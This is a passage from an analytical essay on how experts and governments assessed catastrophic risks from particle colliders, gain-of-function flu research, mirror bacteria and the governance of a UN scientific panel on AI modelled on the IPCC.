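Physicists also used a much weaker argument. Nima Arkani-Hamed told *The New York Times* that there was a minuscule chance the LHC would make dragons that would eat people, because quantum mechanics gives a tiny probability to all sorts of absurd events. Johnson rightly calls this a straw man. The critics had a particular mechanism in mind, and other physicists had published papers suggesting that its first step, making a black hole, was possible.

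The physicist Don Lincoln feared that in court a project's fate might depend on "a silver tongue instead of a scientific fact". His worry about lawyers is fair, but CERN's committee had no one arguing the opposing case. A red team of physicists would have answered both his objection and Johnson's.

### Who could have stopped the colliders

An outsider raised the alarm about RHIC, but in both disputes the laboratory chose who would respond. At Brookhaven, Marburger had appointed the committee. Either he or the Department of Energy, which owned the collider, could have delayed the start. At CERN, the decision belonged to a council representing the 20 member states. None of the committees had the power to stop a collider, and the courts declined to do so.

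The timing made a halt even less likely. CERN appointed its last committee in 2007, when it had nearly finished a machine that cost €6.3 billion. Kent wants scientists and the public to agree on acceptable limits, and independent experts to do the research, well before a laboratory builds anything. Acting on an unwelcome answer would cost much less at that stage.

As far as anyone can tell, the committees were right that the colliders were safe, though not always for the reasons they gave. The 1999 assurance about black holes held for only two years, and Jaffe's committee withdrew the comfortable safety margin it had claimed. The Earth's survival since then is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the feared disasters would be slow. Giddings and Mangano calculated that, if there were one extra dimension, a lasting black hole might need 300,000 years to consume the planet. The absence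 of strangelets after ten years of collisions at RHIC is more reassuring, because those collisions directly tested one of the steps a disaster would need. According to Johnson, Brookhaven had upgraded RHIC and extended its program by 2016 without another safety assessment.

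## Gain-of-function virus research: an advisory board under political pressure

Gain-of-function research alters a germ so that it gains an ability, such as spreading more easily, causing worse disease or infecting a new kind of host. Virologists do it to try to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* explains. The altered germ could escape by accident, or someone could use the published results to make a weapon. The research is mainly a global catastrophic risk, though the highest published estimates imply more than a billion deaths.

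The United States already had a standing body for such questions, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the government created in 2004 to advise on biological research that someone could use to cause harm. Its members included scientists, security experts and a retired judge. It had no power to stop anything, and its staff worked for NIH, the agency that funded much of the research it reviewed.

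### The bird-flu papers

In autumn 2011 the board reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from person to person. Two NIH-funded groups, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research.

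The experiments were over, so the board could only advise on publication. In December it recommended that the journals print the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government passed the recommendation to *Science* and *Nature*, a step that CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called unprecedented. In January flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium, which they extended to about a year.

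Officials had hoped to send the missing details privately to scientists who needed them, but couldn't find a quick way to do it. In February the authors presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting, then revised their papers. On 29 February Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, announced that the government would ask the board to reconsider, according to The Scientist's *Bird Flu Research Reconsidered*.

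The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to back full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to back publication of Fouchier's after further corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records both sides' reasons. The majority thought none of the altered viruses was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought Fouchier's viruses probably were both, and that his paper could help someone cause harm soon. They also doubted that health officials could make much use of the results, because surveillance was too slow to catch a fast-spreading strain before it had spread.

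So the 18 voters disagreed about both what one paper showed and how much risk to accept. NIH and the health secretary accepted the majority's advice. The Dutch government temporarily held back Fouchier's paper under its export-control laws, but both papers had appeared by the end of June.

### Who wrote the agenda?

Two weeks after the vote, someone leaked a letter by Michael Osterholm, a board member and epidemiologist who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. He wrote that NIH had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) sets out his complaints. (Osterholm runs the centre that publishes CIDRAP News, but *Nature* also obtained the letter.) He objected that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves,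 that nobody from front-line bird-flu control spoke, and that the classified security briefing was useless. He thought officials mostly wanted to get the government out of a dilemma, but said he was not suggesting a sinister motive. Susan Ehrlich, the retired judge, had also voted no and said his points were valid.

Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible, replied point by point, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She argued that the board had judged revised papers and new data, so it had not reversed itself. She said officials from the US agriculture department and WHO had covered disease control. She also said that she had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and found no comments from Osterholm, and that other members had told her the security briefing was thorough.

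The change of vote proves little by itself, since the papers had changed and even Osterholm voted to publish Kawaoka's. Patterson also seems right that he could have objected sooner. Her weakest answer was about the experts with conflicts of interest. She said the board members were impartial experts themselves, but a board that includes a judge needs outside advice on laboratory technique, and it got that advice from people its decision would affect. NIH had paid for the experiments and then organised the hearing on them, so even a fair-minded official there could produce a lopsided meeting.

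### One in a thousand or one in 33 billion

In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories reported a series of accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, another CDC laboratory had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. That October the White House paused funding for new gain-of-function studies on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, pending an assessment of the risks and benefits.

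Two estimates soon appeared in the journal *mBio*. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and a leading critic of the research, and Thomas Inglesby, the head of a health security centre, published theirs in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They multiplied two probabilities:

P(pandemic) = P(a worker is infected) × P(the infection spreads worldwide)

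For the chance of an accidental infection, they used American records from high-containment laboratories, which showed four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent a year. For the chance that an infection would start a pandemic, they took a range of 5 to 60 per cent from models of how flu spreads from a single case. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent for each year that one laboratory does the work. Allowing for how many people such a pandemic might infect and kill, they estimated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

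Fouchier answered in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that such an accident in his laboratory would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | An average American high-containment laboratory | His own in Rotterdam, with extra safeguards |
| Accidents that count | All infections, whatever the germ | Infections with viruses |
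| Protective equipment, vaccines, drugs and isolation | No credit beyond what the accident record reflects | Each lowers the risk further |
| Chance of a pandemic per year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 33 billion |

The estimates differ by a factor of between 3 million and 33 million. Fouchier had a point about the accident record, because the infections in it came from other germs, mostly bacteria, and his staff had better protection than most. But most of the gap comes from multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. If six safeguards each stop nine accidents in ten, and they fail independently, only one accident in a million gets past them all.

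But safeguards often fail together. A scientist who believes a sample is harmless may skip several precautions at once, much as the CDC staff did with anthrax. Osterholm had also reminded the board that H1N1 flu returned in 1977 after a 20-year absence. Many scientists think that virus came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, which would mean research has already caused one pandemic.

The formula that Ord and his colleagues used for colliders applies here too. If there is a 1 per cent chance that Fouchier's argument is flawed and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is correct, the chance of a pandemic is at least one in a million a year, about 33,000 times Fouchier's limit. For a flu pandemic that killed 20 million people, that would mean 20 expected deaths a year from one laboratory. This might be acceptable if the research prevented more deaths than that.

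The assessors could all do the arithmetic, but they disagreed about which laboratories resembled Fouchier's and how much to trust his precautions. Their answers matched what they already thought of the research. A government advised only by Fouchier would have heard that there was nothing to decide, and one advised only by Lipsitch and Inglesby would probably have stopped the work.

NIH hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to do an independent study. Its 2016 report ran to about a thousand pages and mostly compared altered germs with natural ones. It did not estimate how likely a pandemic was, because the consultants considered the data on human error in laboratories too poor. The probability therefore remained in dispute. The NSABB used the report to recommend extra review for a small subset of the research.

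The government adopted a review framework along those lines in 2017 and lifted the pause that December. Funding agencies would refer the riskiest proposals to a group in the health department, which would advise on whether the benefits justified the risks. The department didn't name the reviewers, and they considered only three projects in the first five years or so.

### Covid-19 and the meaning of "gain of function"

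Covid-19 appeared in December 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city with an institute that studied and altered bat coronaviruses. NIH had paid for some of that work through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York charity. Many of the first known cases were linked to a market that sold live wild animals, which points to a natural origin, but nobody has found an infected animal from before the outbreak. China has not released records that might show whether the institute had the virus. A WHO advisory group concluded in June 2025 that the evidence favoured spread from animals, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory leak. American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin, and most have low confidence in their conclusions.

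The question became partisan within months. President Trump promoted the idea of a leak in spring 2020 while blaming China for the pandemic, and many of his opponents dismissed it as a conspiracy theory. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, accused Fauci of funding gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Fauci denied it. Paul was using the term in its ordinary sense, while Fauci meant only the narrow category in the 2017 framework, so each could think the other was lying.

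Finding the origin of COVID-19 wouldn't settle the older dispute over gain-of-function research. Laboratories could start the next pandemic even if this virus came from an animal market, and a virus that leaked might have been a natural one that researchers had collected and never altered. But a politician's view of future laboratory work came to signal his position on how the last pandemic began.

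Both sides accuse the other of politicised review, and they have at least four different things in mind.

Some complaints are about appointments. Peter Daszak sat on the international team that WHO sent to Wuhan in early 2021. He was the president of EcoHealth Alliance, which had funded the suspected laboratory he was helping to judge. Scientists on the other side point to the Trump administration's removal of the director of Fauci's old institute in 2025. Several other leaders there were later moved or asked to resign, according to UA.News' *John Powers III to become director of allergy and infectious diseases institute*, which cites the medical news site STAT. Daszak's conflict of interest was a more direct problem than the removals. Governments may replace agency heads, so the removals alone don't show that anyone altered a scientific finding.

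The Wuhan team was also given a biased question. WHO had agreed the team's terms of reference with China, and these focused on animals and food and did not include an audit of the laboratory. The team still called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely", and WHO's director-general later said the team had not examined the possibility enough. Democrats made a similar complaint about a Republican-led House inquiry, which they thought was aimed more at incriminating Fauci than at finding the source.

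The release of findings is harder to judge. In March 2020 five scientists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory scenario was plausible, though some of them had taken the idea seriously in private messages weeks earlier. Their critics see a cover-up. The scientists say that new evidence changed their minds, which is possible, but their published wording was much more confident than their messages. In January 2025 the CIA announced that it had come to favour a laboratory leak, with low confidence, days after a director who had long held that view took office. Officials said the analysis was finished before he arrived. In April the White House replaced a public website about Covid-19 with a page that presented the leak as the true origin, although no agency's evidence justified that certainty.

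Critics of Fauci also argue that virologists who depended on his institute for grants would hesitate to contradict him. That is plausible, but the incentive alone doesn't show that anyone held back. NIH's cancellation of EcoHealth's grant in April 2020 is firmer evidence of interference through funding. It came a week after Trump said at a press briefing that he would end the grant. In 2023 the health department's inspector general found that NIH had cancelled the grant improperly, but also that NIH and EcoHealth had not monitored the research properly.

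China's withholding of records has probably done more than any of this to keep the technical question unanswered. Even a perfectly balanced panel could not answer it without those records.

### From review to ban

In 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader oversight policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The order also cut off federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China and some other countries, and suspended it elsewhere. At the signing, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that the research "does not protect us from pandemics" and that the public could now refuse the risk (Reason, 2025). The president made that decision for the public before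 the assessment, whereas the residents of Cambridge had heard months of evidence before making theirs.

NIH stopped taking applications for such work that week. The replacement policy came more than ten months late. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, a category that includes making mirror organisms. It works in stages:

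1. The lead researcher decides whether a proposal is dangerous, potentially dangerous or neither, and attests to this in writing.
2. For potentially dangerous work, a committee at the researcher's institution helps to write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous.
3. A single federal review body studies both and makes a recommendation.
4. The funding agency decides.

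A researcher who makes a false declaration can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that research isn't dangerous. The body must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the policy doesn't say whether the names will be public. The label "independent third-party" fits the body poorly, since the funding agencies set it up and can apparently ignore its advice. The Executive Office of the President has the final say over how every agency carries out the policy.

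The policy says the banned research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition calls for weighing possible medical benefits against the harm. Whoever classifies a proposal, starting with the researcher, therefore makes part of the risk decision. The harms that count range from an uncontrolled epidemic to trade losses in an important farm product, so two honest scientists could classify the same experiment differently. The American Society for Microbiology, some of whose members do this research, objected that such broad categories would hinder the response to future outbreaks.

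Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to establish the review body. Guidance for institutions was due in mid-November, and agencies had until January 2027 to issue their own rules. The 2025 suspension stays in force until both the guidance and the review body are in place. NIH is also rewriting the recombinant DNA guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes extending them to all biohazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk work.

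### Who could have stopped the work

The government did not request the 2012 review until the two papers were awaiting publication. The board's members saw the full manuscripts and unpublished data and received a secret briefing. This was more than most outside panels get, although NIH chose who would explain the material to them. The board could only advise, and the Dutch export-control authorities had stronger legal power over Fouchier's paper than anyone in the US government did.

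The White House stopped some research in 2014 and again in 2025 by withholding money. That can't stop a company that takes no federal funds, and the 2026 policy concedes that a complete ban would need a new law. Senator Paul has repeatedly proposed legislation for independent oversight, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. His most recent version would require agencies to get a new board's approval before funding high-risk research. Such a board would be much closer to what Posner wanted than to the NSABB.

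Nobody is known to have misused the bird-flu papers since 2012, which mildly favours the majority. The accident estimates are much harder to check. If ten laboratories did this work for ten years, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures would give a 1 to 10 per cent chance of a pandemic, and Fouchier's would give practically none. Both sides would therefore expect no pandemic, so a decade without one wouldn't show which of them was right. Better records of small accidents and near misses could, because those happen often enough to count. Gryphon's consultants looked for such records in 2016 and found too few.

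## Mirror life: assessing an organism that does not exist

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so, unlike gain-of-function research, it has no record of laboratory accidents to argue over. In December 2024, 38 scientists nevertheless warned that such a bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world. They asked that nobody create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe.

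Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to line up with the other. Chemists call this chirality. Living things mostly use one form of each molecule, building proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed units. Enzymes and immune cells recognise molecules partly by shape, so they often fail to bind to the mirror version.

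Chemists have made mirror-image molecules for decades. Some could become useful drugs, because the body is slow to break them down. These molecules can't multiply, but a mirror bacterium, with all its chiral molecules reversed, could.

### From molecules to epidemics

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, set out the warning in the journal *Science*. Their argument has five main steps:

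1. Some nutrients have no handedness, so a mirror bacterium could find food in the environment and inside other organisms.
2. Immune systems would often fail to recognise it, or would respond weakly.
3. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin and gut. The immune system normally clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying until they killed their host.
4. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror ones, and many of the creatures that eat bacteria might leave them alone.
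5. The bacteria could therefore spread through many ecosystems, and nobody could distribute remedies widely enough to get rid of them.

The second step has the most direct evidence. In experiments, mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI 2025) adds that almost all the known microbial molecules that alert the human immune system are chiral. But the experiments tested proteins, not living bacteria, and the later steps depend on how the whole organism would feed, compete and evolve, which nobody has observed.

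The *Science* article, which has 38 authors, gives no probability. It states that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes this as a warning of existential risk, a phrase the *Science* article doesn't use. Deaths on that scale would clearly be a global catastrophe, but the *Science* article leaves open whether humanity would survive.

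### The people who had wanted to build it

The worry is more than thirty years old. Ireland quotes scientists who wrote in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life" and that anyone planning to make them should consider this first. The danger was not obvious even to experts. According to Jason Crawford's essay *Biological risk from the mirror world*, when *WIRED* asked the geneticist George Church about mirror pathogens in 2010, he first replied that they couldn't infect people.

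Meanwhile, in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to teams at the University of California, San Diego, and Yale to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", as the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) records. Public funders in China and Europe supported related work.

Some recipients of that American money later signed the warning, as did Church. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names two more signatories, the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, who had once hoped to help create mirror life. The group also recruited people from other fields. Two plant scientists joined by invitation, according to The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"*. Most of the 38 signatories say they were sceptical at first.

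The physicists who assessed the risks of the atomic bomb and the colliders generally wanted the work to go ahead. Several of the scientists who warned about mirror life had also wanted work on it to go ahead, but concluded that it shouldn't. That makes their warning more believable than a reassurance from them would have been, though they could still be wrong about the biology.

No government had asked for the assessment. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a long interest in catastrophic risks, helped pay for it, according to a forum post introducing the *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, the 299-page analysis behind the article. Open Philanthropy, the Sloan, Packard and Moore foundations and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison then supported the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organises further discussion. Eleven of the 38 authors sit on the fund's advisory committee.

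The authors also had to decide whether to publish, since a warning might prompt someone to try making a mirror bacterium. They reasoned that making one within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, so a reckless group would need help from well-meaning scientists and funders. Publishing would alert those potential helpers while telling the group little it could use soon. That reasoning seems right while the technology is so far off, but it becomes weaker as mirror bacteria become easier to make.

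### Two years of meetings

Other bodies took up the warning within weeks. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) summarises a roundtable that Britain's chief scientific adviser held in January 2025, and the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records an American workshop. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* is a brief for the UN Secretary-General. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) sets out RAND's plan. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) covers the German review and several of the conferences, and Ireland's article covers UNESCO.

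| Body | What it concluded | Its authority |
|---|---|---|
| British roundtable, January 2025 | Mirror organisms are at least decades away. Prevent replicating ones, but don't ban all mirror research | Advice to officials, not government policy |
| German Central Committee on Biological Safety, 2025 | The main findings of the 2024 analysis are sound | Advisory |
| Conference at Asilomar, February 2025 | Nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that the risks aren't severe | A statement that participants could sign |
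| Institut Pasteur, Paris, June 2025 | Support for developing rules and safeguards | None |
| University of Manchester, September 2025 | Discussion of where to draw red lines, without a settled answer | None |
| National Academies workshop, September 2025 | No consensus finding. Speakers disagreed about the threat and the evidence | None |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | A precautionary worldwide moratorium | Advisory |
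| UN Scientific Advisory Board, 2026 | Mirror molecules carry low risk and replicating mirror life extremely high risk. Set up a global forum and define red lines | Advice to the Secretary-General |
| RAND, July 2026 | Stop anyone from creating mirror life, and work with China to do it | Recommendations to the US government |

The National University of Singapore held another conference on 28 September 2026, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Alto Adige's *Scienziati a Singapore chiedono lo stop alla creazione di 'vita speculare'* reports that researchers there, led by Matthew Chang, have called for a ban on creating mirror organisms.

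None of these bodies can stop an experiment. UNESCO's committee had already called for a moratorium in 2015, on editing the genes of human embryos (Gènéthique, *Unesco's International Bioethics Committee calls for a moratorium on DNA editing techniques*). Three years later a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited twins.

The list also makes the agreement look more independent than it is. The authors' fund requested and paid for the National Academies workshop and coordinated the Paris, Manchester and Singapore conferences, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies*. Chang signed the 2024 article, as did two of the 12 people at the British roundtable and one of the ten people who wrote RAND's strategy. That strategy takes the expert assessment of the danger "seriously" and plans around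 it. The fund also provides the secretariat for a policy group described in Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, and two of that group's four chairs signed the article.

This isn't improper. People who think they have found a catastrophe ought to tell everyone they can, and few others know the subject. But two warnings, like two safety arguments, protect against error only if they don't share the same mistake. The German review is probably the best outside check. Cuéllar and his co-authors call it independent, though one of them, David Relman, also signed the 2024 article.

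A warning can also lose its qualifications as people repeat it. The UN board's summary says mirror life could threaten humanity with catastrophe "in some scenarios". The Carnegie page quotes a sentence from the board that lacks those words, though that sentence may come from elsewhere in the board's brief.

### Is the danger real?

Critics doubt both that anyone can make mirror life soon and that it would thrive. Participants in the British roundtable noted that nobody understands how molecules become a living, replicating cell even in ordinary biology. They also pointed out that being a mirror image could hurt a bacterium as well as hide it, because many germs cause disease by latching onto or entering their host's cells, and a mirror germ might be unable to do so. Ireland reports another doubt, that immune systems may cope with mirror shapes better than the warning assumes, because they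 rely heavily on certain sugar structures to tell harmless cells from harmful ones, and species already differ in the handedness of those sugars.

Adamala and colleagues reply that a mirror bacterium wouldn't need special means of attack if nothing stopped it from growing. The British notes partly support this, saying that even a little growth inside the body could do harm. They also say it is unknown whether the bacterium's greater ability to hide would outweigh its weaker ability to infect, which seems fair.

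The disagreement about antibiotics is sharper. According to the British notes, some existing antibiotics could clear a mirror infection, but later computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggested that few would work. Even effective antibiotics would be impractical for treating an entire forest.

Estimates of the timing also vary. The authors said at least a decade, the British roundtable said at least decades, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives 10 to 30 years. The biologist Stuart Newman expects mirror organisms within five years, according to the campaign site GMWatch. The same site quotes critics who think scientists are worrying about a distant danger to avoid talking about gain-of-function research. The American policy of July 2026 weakens that complaint somewhat, because it restricts work on both.

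### Measuring a risk without creating it

The British notes concede that people won't understand many of the risks of mirror life "unless it comes into being". A ban on creating it would therefore prevent the most informative experiment. Arthur Kantrowitz, the engineer behind the science court, complained that restrictions can keep anyone from discovering that a fear was groundless. According to the Congressional Research Service, some researchers are not convinced that calling for a moratorium is prudent so long before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or dangerous.

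Kalra and colleagues answer that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They reject the usual approach of adjusting the rules as the science develops, because they expect few reliable warning signs. More than 125 people took that approach at a meeting hosted by two American universities. They discussed how oversight could evolve alongside the science "rather than debating whether such work should ever occur", according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). If Kalra and colleagues are right about the warning signs, the participants left out the most important question, which is whether the work should be done at all.

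Scientists can test parts of the argument without making the organism. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants laboratories to check whether immune systems would miss mirror bacteria, and his centre has drawn up a list of low-risk experiments. Speakers at the National Academies workshop suggested testing agreed mirror components in animals or lab-grown tissue. Researchers at Strathclyde and Durham have proposed detecting mirror cells with light and plan to try the method on safe, ordinary organisms, according to Newsbeast's *Τι είναι η «καθρεφτική ζωή»*.

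These tests could weaken the warning more easily than they could confirm it. If immune systems reacted strongly to mirror components, unchecked infections would be much less likely. If they barely reacted, the questions about food, predators and ecosystems would still be open. No acceptable experiment can remove all the uncertainty, so somebody has to decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

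The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria think the organisms would bring little benefit, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. The British participants were less sure, because chemists can't yet make some promising molecules in large quantities, and producing them at that scale is a main reason for wanting a mirror organism. So a ban might deprive patients of some drugs or make them more expensive. That would be a real loss, but it would have to be enormous to justify even a small chance of the disaster these scientists describe.

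### Where to draw the line

A rule against mirror organisms could also restrict harmless chemistry. The British warning is about banning all mirror research, but the 38 scientists don't propose that, or any new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules. They do want to stop anyone from making certain components that would bring a living mirror cell closer, and to consider monitoring orders for some materials. There is a real disagreement here, because drug makers might want one of the components that safety researchers would rather nobody built.

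The British notes suggest limiting the length of mirror DNA that anyone may make, but point out that this could obstruct its use for storing data. Some participants in the National Academies workshop wanted clear stopping points, while another thought it premature to choose any safety measures. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says that no established method exists for deciding which research to restrict. Fady argues that scientists can at least agree now not to do research that leads directly to mirror life, and can settle the harder cases later. Such an agreement would sacrifice almost nothing, and it's difficult to see a good reason to wait.

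### Was restraint easy?

A common explanation for the lack of resistance is that nobody had to give up anything valuable. A reader commenting on *Biological risk from the mirror world* contrasted mirror life with fossil fuels, AI and nuclear weapons, which people keep because they are useful. Cuéllar and his co-authors similarly contrast it with nuclear weapons, which already existed and gave their owners a strategic advantage when diplomats began trying to control them.

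The small sums involved fit this explanation. Cuéllar and colleagues suggest that $500 million to $1 billion might speed up the creation of mirror bacteria. The two American grants of 2019 came to less than 1 per cent of that. No company was selling mirror bacteria and no government is known to have been racing to build them, whereas AI developers face strong commercial pressure to continue.

But a lack of money and rivalry can't be the whole explanation. Gain-of-function research had little commercial money behind it and no obvious race between states, yet flu researchers ended their voluntary moratorium after about a year and have defended the work ever since. They had working experiments, careers built on them, and a public health argument that many colleagues accepted. Would-be builders of mirror cells had mostly plans, and they could keep working on mirror molecules or ordinary synthetic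 cells. Some of the most prominent were also among those raising the alarm.

It is also too early to say that restraint has held. Nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in 2025, so the absence of one is not evidence of restraint. Some scientists have abandoned the goal and several American funders have refused to pay for it, which is better evidence. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. The RAND Forecasting Initiative found in late 2025 that no major international non-governmental funder had yet adopted a policy specific to mirror life.

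Church has pointed to two recent advances that may bring mirror life closer, according to Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026). Kalra and colleagues think someone might still pursue it because they don't believe the warning, trust their own safeguards, or imagine they could control it as a weapon. They want the United States to promise never to build it, even if it suspects others of doing so, and to avoid secrecy or accusations that could start a race. One of the Carnegie group's chairs, Chenli Liu, runs a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute and signed the 2024 warning, which should help. But the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such programmes, so rivals would need a way to check that each was keeping its promise.

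### Who could stop it

The 38 authors could read everything known about the relevant biology, but they had no organism to examine and no power over anyone else's laboratory. Funders have more power over laboratories, and the strongest rule so far is probably the US policy of July 2026, which bars federal money for making mirror organisms. It doesn't bind private donors or other countries, and the Congressional Research Service had already warned that a US-only moratorium might encourage scientists to move abroad.

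Nobody can yet say whether the warning against creating mirror bacteria is correct. If everyone follows it, nobody will ever observe how a mirror bacterium behaves in the wild, so a false alarm would look the same as a disaster averted. The immune experiments could still show within a few years whether one of the main steps in the argument is wrong.

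## AI: international scientific panels on the model of the climate panel

The scientists who warned about mirror life had to organise most of the international discussion themselves, but the United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI that reports every year. People often compare it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988.

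### How the climate panel works

The IPCC reviews published research in cycles of six or seven years and does no research of its own.

1. Governments agree on an outline for the report.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the panel's elected bureau picks the authors from among them.
3. The authors write chapters assessing the published research.
4. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors have to respond to every comment.
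5. Government delegates go through a short summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on every sentence. They accept the long chapters behind it as a whole.

The authors also use words with fixed meanings, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent.

Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, explains that this procedure tries to involve governments enough that they don't ignore the panel, without giving them so much control that nobody trusts it. Governments are most likely to gain too much control during the line-by-line approval. Because delegates work by consensus, a single country can hold up a sentence for hours. The authors can refuse wording that their chapters don't support, but they can't force delegates to keep a sentence, so the usual damage is omission. In 2014, for example, delegates cut charts that grouped countries' emissions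 by income. The benefit of the approval process is that a government can't easily disown a summary it has approved.

### The 1995 dispute over one chapter

The best-known accusation of political editing concerns a chapter rather than a summary. In November 1995 delegates in Madrid approved a summary stating that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". Benjamin Santer, the American climate scientist who led the chapter supporting that statement, then revised the chapter. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused him in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review. Seitz listed passages expressing doubt that had disappeared after scientists accepted the text, including a statement that no study had shown clear evidence that greenhouse gases were the cause of observed climate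 changes.

Santer and about 40 colleagues replied that the rules required him to respond to comments from reviewers and governments, including those made in Madrid. He had also removed a closing summary because the other chapters didn't have one. The published chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. The IPCC's chairman supported him, and later assessments found much stronger evidence of human influence.

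Santer had the better case, but the rules had left him open to attack. They were unclear about how late an author could make changes, and the American government had asked that the chapters not be finalized until after the Madrid meeting. An outsider who saw only the two versions couldn't tell an honest revision from a political one. The IPCC later appointed review editors to check how authors deal with comments.

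### Forty experts and two votes against

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, without a vote. The idea came from an advisory body on AI set up by Secretary-General António Guterres, according to Minkara. Under the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel is to produce one report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, plus shorter briefs. The reports must draw on existing research and be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they can't cover military uses of AI.

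The resolution called for an open competition for the 40 seats. The Inquirer reports that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Guterres then recommended a list for the Assembly to appoint. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The United States and China, which together have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, therefore hold four seats between them.

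In February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the list of panel members. The General Assembly approved it by 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and objected to attempts to regulate or stifle a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer reported that American officials also complained of authoritarian influence and an opaque selection process.

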